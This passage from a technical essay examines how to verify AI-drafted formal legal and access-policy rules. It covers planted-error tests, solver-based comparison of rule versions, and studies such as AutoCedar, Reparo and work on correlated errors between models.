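Suppose the 60 planted errors include ten of each of six kinds, and the six errors that pass the tests are all added conditions. The gate then misses 60% of added conditions and none of the other kinds. If the authoring model makes all six kinds of mistake equally often, the overall miss rate is 10%. If a changed model makes half of its mistakes by adding conditions, the miss rate rises to 30%, although the tests are the same. If the new model also makes a kind of mistake that nobody planted, the calculation leaves it out.

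Models seem to differ in this way, at least when they judge cases directly. Simpson and colleagues list five difficult crew cases from March 2026, each with three runs per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed the same two cases in every run and got the other three right. Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company, gave one correct answer in 15 runs. GPT-5.4 got all 15 right.

To keep the planted errors realistic, an operator can take them from wrong drafts written by several models. Reusing drafts that the gate rejected would give a detection rate of 100%, because the same tests would catch them again. The operator should instead work out what the model misunderstood and plant that misunderstanding in other clauses. The collection should also include drafts that passed the tests but failed a hidden set or a comparison with the reference rule.

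The operator can also design tests around the mistakes of three models and try them on the mistakes of a fourth. If the tests catch 95% of the mistakes from the first three but only 70% from the fourth, the 70% is the better guide to what might happen after an unannounced change. That figure comes from only one model, so it is worth repeating the exercise with a different model left out each time.

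### A direct trial of the open question

Planted errors can only suggest how a gate would cope with a changed model. To answer the question about silent drift more directly, someone could run the following trial:

1. Choose clauses that have both a reference rule and an expert test suite, and keep these fixed throughout.
2. Have successive versions of an authoring model write each clause many times from the same source text and prompt, with the same limit on attempts.
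3. Put every draft through the gate.
4. Use a solver to compare every accepted rule set with the reference rule across all possible cases.
5. Compare the false-pass shares of the different versions.

The trial needs a fairly large number of accepted rule sets. If the false-pass shares under two versions are really *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an average of *p*, the number needed from each version is

n = (1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

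Telling a false-pass share of 2% from one of 8% takes about 206 accepted rule sets per version. About 4 of them would be wrong at 2%, and about 16 at 8%. A more cautious test designed for such small counts needs about 240 per version. Telling 2% from 4% takes about 1,140. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

These numbers again assume independent drafts. If the trial instead uses ten drafts of each clause, and results for drafts of the same clause have a correlation of 0.5, the required number is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large, or about 1,130 instead of 206. Using the same clauses for both versions offsets some of this increase, because a difficult clause is then difficult for both. It is still better to use many clauses with a few drafts of each. The reference rules are the main expense, since drafting and comparisons need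 no expert time.

The solver should also check the rejected drafts. Calculating the true miss rate requires knowing how many wrong drafts the gate caught, and the check will also show whether the gate rejected any correct ones. The estimate will be rough. If 22 of 224 drafts are wrong and 4 of those 22 pass, the estimated miss rate is 18%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 39%. Planted errors are still useful alongside the trial because an operator can make as many as it needs.

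Existing studies cover parts of this design. When Chishti and colleagues compared Claude models, tasks that required data in a strict format changed most between models, while database and login functions stayed stable. But they had no reference version, so their study doesn't show how many passing answers were wrong. Ron and colleagues had a reference program, but they compared different agent systems rather than successive versions of one model. Neither study used legal rules.

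Even the full trial would substitute announced versions for silent changes. Two announced versions probably differ more than a model does before and after a silent change, so the trial might exaggerate the effect. An operator that already runs repeated authoring tasks could collect evidence about real silent changes by keeping every draft and comparing those written before and after any change that monitoring detects.

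## Comparing new rules with old rules and with independently written ones

Few operators have a reference rule for every clause, but anyone who replaces a rule set has the old version to compare against. If the rules are in a language that solvers can handle, a solver can compare the two versions on every possible case, including the ones nobody thought to test. For such rules, this is the strongest check an operator can add to a test gate.

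### How a solver compares two versions

The operator uses the same kind of formula as for checking planted errors, with the version in use in place of the reference rule:

(old rule) XOR (new rule)

The solver also needs basic constraints, such as "anyone with 1,000 flight hours also has 500", so that it doesn't return impossible cases. If no case satisfies the formula, the two versions give everyone the same answer.

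Suppose the correct crew rule is in use, the Act hasn't changed, and a rewrite produces rule A, which exempts veterans only if they are 60 or over. The solver might return an unlicensed 40-year-old with 1,200 hours on an orbital mission. The old rule accepts this person and rule A rejects them.

That is only one example, and some of its details may be irrelevant. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, use a procedure that reduces each example to the conditions that matter:

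1. Take the case that the solver returned and remove one condition.
2. Ask whether the two versions still disagree in every case that fits the remaining conditions. If they do, leave the condition out. If not, put it back.
3. Repeat for each condition. The ones left form a minimal pattern of disagreement.
4. Exclude all cases that fit this pattern and ask the solver for another disagreement. Stop when there are none.

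In the example, the type of mission drops out of the pattern because rule A refuses this person on either type. The other conditions stay because rule A would accept the same person with a licence or at age 60, and both versions would refuse them with fewer than 1,000 hours. The pattern is therefore a veteran under 60 without a licence. The solver finds no further disagreement, so this pattern covers everything the rewrite changed, and the six tests with full MC/DC coverage missed it.

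If the new version is rule B, which leaves out the orbital limit, the procedure returns two patterns, both involving people aged 60 or over on orbital missions. One covers those with under 500 hours, and the other covers those with under 1,000 hours and no licence.

### Putting the differences to an expert

Two versions of a large rule can differ in more ways than an expert could read through. Vernie and Grabmair compared versions of EU provisions, and one pair had 58,283 patterns of disagreement. They grouped the patterns by *root cause*, the deepest part of the rules where the two versions are already bound to give different answers. Both of rule B's patterns come from the exemption for over-60s, so they would be in the same group.

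From each group, Vernie and Grabmair took the pattern with the fewest conditions, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned it into a short story that ends with a question. They kept at most 25 stories per provision. For rule A, a story might read, "A 45-year-old has 1,200 flight hours and no pilot's licence. Does this person meet the flight-readiness requirement?"

The expert should answer from the Act, without knowing which version gave which answer. Here the answer is yes, so the new rule is wrong, and the case goes into the test suite. If the expert's answer had matched the new version's, the rules in use would be wrong, and the operator would need to find the people those rules had affected. If the Act supports both answers, the case belongs in the record of disputed readings.

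Vernie and Grabmair didn't measure whether the stories matched the patterns behind them. An operator should therefore check that the facts in each story lead the two versions to different results. It also helps to separate people who would newly qualify from people who would newly be refused, and to run both versions on past applications to count the people in each group.

### When the law itself has changed

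After an amendment, the old and new versions should differ, and the operator needs to know whether they differ in the right cases. Suppose Parliament lifts the orbital limit for over-60s. Exactly three of the 24 kinds of case should then change from "refuse" to "accept", the same three that rule B used to get wrong.

An expert can describe the people the amendment should affect before the model rewrites anything. The solver then searches for two kinds of mistake:

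(old XOR new) and not affected

affected and not (old XOR new)

The first formula finds people whose answer changed even though the amendment doesn't concern them. If the new rule lifts the limit but also makes rule A's mistake, this search returns the unlicensed veteran under 60. The second formula finds people whose answer should have changed but didn't. If the model ignored the amendment, this search returns someone over 60 on an orbital mission.

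Someone other than the model that writes the rule has to describe the affected group. Otherwise, the same misreading of the amendment could appear in both the description and the rule.

### From access policies to eligibility rules

Engineers developed this kind of comparison for access-control policies, which determine who may open a file or use a service. Like an eligibility rule, such a policy takes facts and returns yes or no. In 2005, Fisler, Krishnamurthi, Meyerovich and Tschantz described Margrave, a tool that could show how an edit to a policy changed its decisions. They called this *change-impact analysis*.

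Amazon Web Services (AWS) later built Zelkova, which uses a solver to answer questions about cloud access policies. A newer policy language, Cedar, comes with a tool that checks whether two policies allow exactly the same requests, or whether one allows everything the other does. If not, it returns a specific request as proof. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) builds on this tool.

The one-way comparison is also useful for law. If an amendment only widens an exemption, the operator can require the new version to accept everyone the old one accepted. That check would catch Rule A's mistake even if nobody had described the affected group.

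### What the comparison can miss

A first draft has no old version to compare it with, and an old version may be wrong. If the authoring model misread a clause last year and misreads it the same way today, the solver finds no difference. The comparison catches new errors, including those that silent drift introduces, but not old ones that the rewrite preserves.

Old rules aren't necessarily correct. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected access policies written in three policy languages from 228 public software projects. Depending on the language, 41% to 56% of the developers' own policies failed the language's official validator. Some failed because configuration files were missing rather than because their logic was faulty.

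The two versions also have to use the same facts. If the old rules store a person's age and the new ones store a date of birth, the solver treats these values as unrelated unless someone defines how they are related. Mostofa and colleagues could compare their generated policies directly with the developers' policies only in Cedar, where a separate file fixes the names. In the other two languages, the versions could use different names for the same things.

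The opposite problem is harder to notice. If an amendment excludes simulator time from flight hours, the text of the crew rule can stay the same while the meaning of one of its facts changes. The solver then reports no difference, although some people should now get a different answer.

The choice of facts can also make it impossible to write a correct rule. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who lets her band download a new album. If the system records only that a user is a "band member", members of any band can download it. A correct rule depends on which band made the album. Once a reviewer has approved the wrong list of facts, no later comparison can detect the mistake, because every version has to use that list.

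Solvers can usually handle yes-or-no facts, dates and simple sums, but they may give no answer when a rule multiplies two unknown amounts or depends on the meaning of free text. Similarly, in 7 of 20 disputed cases in *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), the solver couldn't tell whether the dispute was settled, because that depended on background information available only as ordinary text. An operator should treat an "unknown" result as a failed check. If a clause depends on an official's discretion, a person has to supply that judgment to the solver as a fact.

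### Nine models and ten EU provisions

For a first draft, an operator can have several models write the rule separately and compare their versions. Vernie and Grabmair tried this in May 2026 with ten provisions of EU law, including parts of the data protection regulation, the AI Act and the rules on state aid. Nine models from nine companies each wrote one version of every provision, which gave 90 versions and 360 pairs to compare within provisions. The models received only the text of each provision, without related articles, official guidance or case law.

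Each version was a tree of conditions joined by "and" or "or", with negation where needed. The models chose their own conditions, so one might use two where another used five. Claude Opus 4.6 matched conditions that meant the same thing across versions. It was the most consistent of the three models the researchers tried, but they could not measure whether its matches were correct.

The solver then compared each pair down to the most detailed conditions that both versions contained, and ignored anything more detailed. Vernie and Grabmair call the share of a version that is compared its *coverage*, which is different from test coverage. For a pair, they multiply the two shares and take the square root. If all five conditions of one version and five of the seven in the other are compared, the pair's coverage is √(5/5 × 5/7), or about 0.85.

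When coverage was below 0.2, 97% of the pairs gave the same answer in every case. This agreement meant little, because the solver had almost nothing left to compare. An operator who reports that two versions agree should also report how much of each version the comparison covered.

The researchers therefore concentrated on the 304 pairs with coverage of at least 0.4. Only about half of these were equivalent. Versions that shared more structure didn't agree more often. In the quarter of pairs with the highest coverage, 42% were equivalent, and across all the pairs the correlation between coverage and the number of disagreements was 0.09.

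Two versions can contain the same concepts in the same places and still decide many cases differently, even if the only change is one "or" in place of "and". So a reviewer who reads two rule sets and finds them similar has learned little about whether they give the same answers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's versions differed from the other model's version in 71% of its pairs, and Qwen 3.5's did in 32%. Vernie and Grabmair warn against reading this as a ranking, because if only one model's version of a provision were correct, it would differ from all the others.

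The comparison produced 148 stories for lawyers to consider. One concerns a system that infers people's race from their faces and is sold to police forces. Four models' rules prohibit it under Article 5 of the AI Act, and four allow it. The article exempts "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and also mentions law enforcement. The rules that allow the system treat law enforcement as a separate exemption, while those that prohibit it also require the data to have been lawfully acquired. Lawyers and campaigners also disagree about what this sentence of the article means. A majority vote could not have decided the case because the models split evenly, but an expert can tell from the story which question to settle.

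In another story, a clause in a gym contract limits the gym's liability for injuries. EU law can treat such a clause as unfair if the customer had no chance to negotiate it. The manager improvised the wording and can't prove that the customer negotiated it. For a clause to be unfair, Kimi K2.5's rule required both that the gym had drafted it in advance and that the gym couldn't prove negotiation, so this clause counted as fair. The rules from Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 required only one of the two conditions, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct.

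However, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 also made the same mistake. Both treated drafting in advance as part of the definition of a clause that nobody negotiated, although the directive gives it only as one situation in which a clause always counts as not negotiated. Because both versions contained the error, comparing them couldn't reveal it. The researchers found it by reading the rules.

### Systems that check one formalisation against another

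AutoCedar, built by Vatsa and colleagues, uses two limits in place of the missing old version. A *floor* describes requests the policy must allow, and a *ceiling* describes the most it may allow. A model splits the written requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer approves each one, shown beside the sentence it came from. Software then assembles the floors and ceilings from the approved conditions.

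A model writes the policy only after that. Cedar's solver-based tool checks the policy against the limits. If a check fails, the tool reports whether to tighten or loosen the policy and gives the model a request that the policy gets wrong. The limits stay fixed, so the model can't pass by changing them.

Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 cases with a known correct policy. It produced an equivalent policy in 178 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model, GPT-6-Luna, wrote the policy directly. Three AutoCedar runs didn't finish. The other 197 policies all passed their limits, but 19 were wrong, a false-pass share of 9.6%.

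In all 19 cases, the limits were wrong. In 16, the floor required the policy to allow something the correct policy denied. In two, the ceiling was too low, and one case had both faults. The solver covered every possible request, which is far more thorough than a test suite, but it checked the policies against a misreading of the requirements.

Reparo, a system by Mostofa and colleagues, uses different models to write access policies and to test them. Claude Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a policy from a project's code, comments and documentation. GPT-5.4 or GLM-5.2 then used the same material to write test requests with expected answers.

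| Policy language | Policy gave the expected answer | Sampled tests that reviewers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2–99.6% | 96.9% |
| Cedar | 82.0–86.5% | 93.1% |
| Rego | 76.3–80.2% | 91.5% |

The languages differ partly because people write different kinds of rules in them. Four out of five OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more. Eligibility rules with several exceptions are more like the Cedar and Rego tests.

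It is hard to infer accuracy from the agreement figures. Some disagreements came from faulty tests, since reviewers rejected 3% to 9% of the 390 tests they sampled. But when a policy and a test disagreed, a model looked at the evidence again and could change the expected answer. This recheck would have missed tests that agreed with the policy because both were wrong. Mostofa and colleagues warn that the two sets of models may make correlated errors because both worked from the same evidence.

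Acar and Goldweber had Claude Opus 4.6 write several formal versions of AWS security requirements, then used a solver to order them from strictest to loosest. To choose between them, the model started from a strict version and judged at each step whether the extra cases allowed by the next, looser version would still meet the requirement. The search stopped when they would not.

One requirement said that every method in a web service must have logging switched on. The model wrote ten versions of this rule. The largest group of equivalent versions had four members and accepted a service with no methods. Another group, with three members, required at least one method. AWS treats the absence of any logging as a violation, so the group of three was right and a majority vote would have picked the wrong version.

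The versions disagreed on 20 of the study's 64 requirements. For those 20, an expert judged whether each method's choice would let a violation through.

| How the version was chosen | Let a violation through | Too strict | Matched the expert's version | Rejected every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| A model picks the most typical version | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| A model judges each version separately | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
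| A model judges the steps between versions | 0 | 2 | 18 | 0 |

The last two rows used the same model, so the improvement came from asking about small differences instead of whole formulas. In a second study with 152 requirements, though, the method let a violation through at least three times.

Acar and Goldweber count a version that is too strict as safe. That makes sense for cloud security, but an eligibility rule that is too strict excludes people who qualify. A legal team could instead take the strictest and loosest plausible versions and send every case where the two differ to an expert.

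Another approach is a round trip, in which a model describes a rule in words and then writes a new rule from the description. A solver compares the new rule with the original. Vatsa and colleagues cite an earlier round-trip study of access policies in which 45.8% of the policies from models without a reasoning mode were equivalent to the correct policy, compared with 93.7% of those from reasoning models.

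A round trip can reveal an unclear description, but it can't show that the original rule matches the law. Rule B translates correctly into "people aged 60 or over are exempt" and back. Someone has to compare the description with the statute to notice that the orbital limit is missing.

### How much agreement is worth

For a yes-or-no rule, two versions that are both wrong about a case must give the same wrong answer. The value of their agreement as evidence therefore depends on how often both are wrong about the same case.

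Suppose each of two versions is wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of cases and both are wrong on 1%, so only 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Now suppose that when one version is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time. Both are then right on 86% of cases and wrong on 6%, so 6.5% of the agreed answers are wrong. The versions also disagree on only 8% of cases instead of 18%, so an operator who judged quality by disagreement would think the second pair was better.

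Ron and colleagues' experiment with coding agents had shown that one difficult passage can strongly link the errors of different models. Two studies from July 2026 measured shared errors on a larger scale, again in ordinary software.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests and compared which of the remaining tests each one failed. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, they should share about

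F₁ × F₂ / T

failures. Two programs that each fail 3 of 10 tests should share 0.9 failures on average. In a typical problem, about 66% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than this. On tests with extreme or unusual inputs, the figure was 72%.

Combining programs by majority vote raised the average share of fully correct results from 88% to 90% with three programs and to 91% with five. The next table shows this improvement as a fraction of what voting would have achieved if the programs' errors were independent.

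| What varied between the programs | Three programs, same | Three programs, different | Five programs, same | Five programs, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, while changing the prompt made little difference. Even when a prompt asked for an unconventional solution, the programs failed on much the same inputs. The improvement also depended on which models were combined. The pair whose errors overlapped least, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible improvement with three programs and 69% with five. However, no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone.

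Errors that look different can also share the same underlying mistake. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same basic mistake: they used overall totals when the task depended on how values were arranged on a grid. Two legal rules could likewise share a misreading of a clause but fail for different applicants because they differ elsewhere.

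Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, added programs written by people. They took thousands of old submissions to a programming website, written before language models were in common use, and compared them with programs from 14 models for the same three problems. They measured how much less often both programs in a pair failed on a case than a single program did:

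improvement = (average failure rate of one program) / (average rate at which both fail)

For a test gate, the lower rate is the rate of errors a comparison of two versions would miss. The table shows the improvement for two of the problems, at a chosen failure rate for single programs.

| Problem | Failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | If errors were independent |
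|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Pairing a human program with a model program worked best in almost all comparisons. Drawing two programs at random from a mixed pool worked less well, because many pairs then had two human programs or two model programs. For 3n+1, the random mix gave an improvement of only 561.

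The main reason is that people and models found different cases difficult. On about three-quarters of the test cases in 3n+1, 43% of the human programs failed, but only 2.5% of those from commercial models did. On the third problem, programs from models of all kinds failed at a high rate on nearly every test, while human programs did much better. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models misread a detail such as the required output format, which would be a shared misreading of the specification.

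They also varied the models' temperature. A higher temperature made the errors of two model-written programs less alike on two of the three problems, but produced fewer working programs. Temperature made no difference when one program was written by a human and the other by a model. Using two programming languages often helped, though this is of limited use to an operator whose engine accepts only one.

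These results come from three small puzzles, and some of the largest ratios mean little. Pairing human programs with those of weaker models on 3n+1 gave an improvement ratio of more than 2.9 million, but almost all the reliability came from the human program. The people who wrote the human programs worked without AI, but a lawyer who starts from a language model's draft may adopt its misreading, which would reduce the benefit of having a separate author.

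The best second version of a legal rule is therefore one that a person writes from the source text without seeing any model's draft. If that takes too much expert time, the next best is a version written by a strong model from a different company. Running the same model again with another prompt adds little.

### When every version is wrong together

Researchers often use disagreement between a model's answers as a warning of error. One common measure, *semantic entropy*, groups the answers that mean the same thing and calculates how evenly they are spread:

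entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. The ten versions of the logging requirement fell into groups of four, three, two and one, which gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. If all ten had been equivalent, the entropy would have been zero, whether they were all right or all wrong. That was the result for 44 of Acar and Goldweber's 64 requirements.

None of the methods in this section can detect a shared misreading by comparing the versions alone. Acar and Goldweber used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the versions, judge them and look for errors in the results, and they acknowledge that it could misread a requirement the same way each time. The studies found such errors only through outside checks, such as comparison with a known correct policy, a test on the real AWS service or a person reading the source.

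An expert should therefore also answer some cases on which all the versions agree, without seeing the rules' answers. If these cases are chosen at random, the expert's answers can be used to put a limit on the error rate among all such cases, as with a single rule set. The expert should also check at least one case for every exemption in the source text, even if all the versions agree on it.
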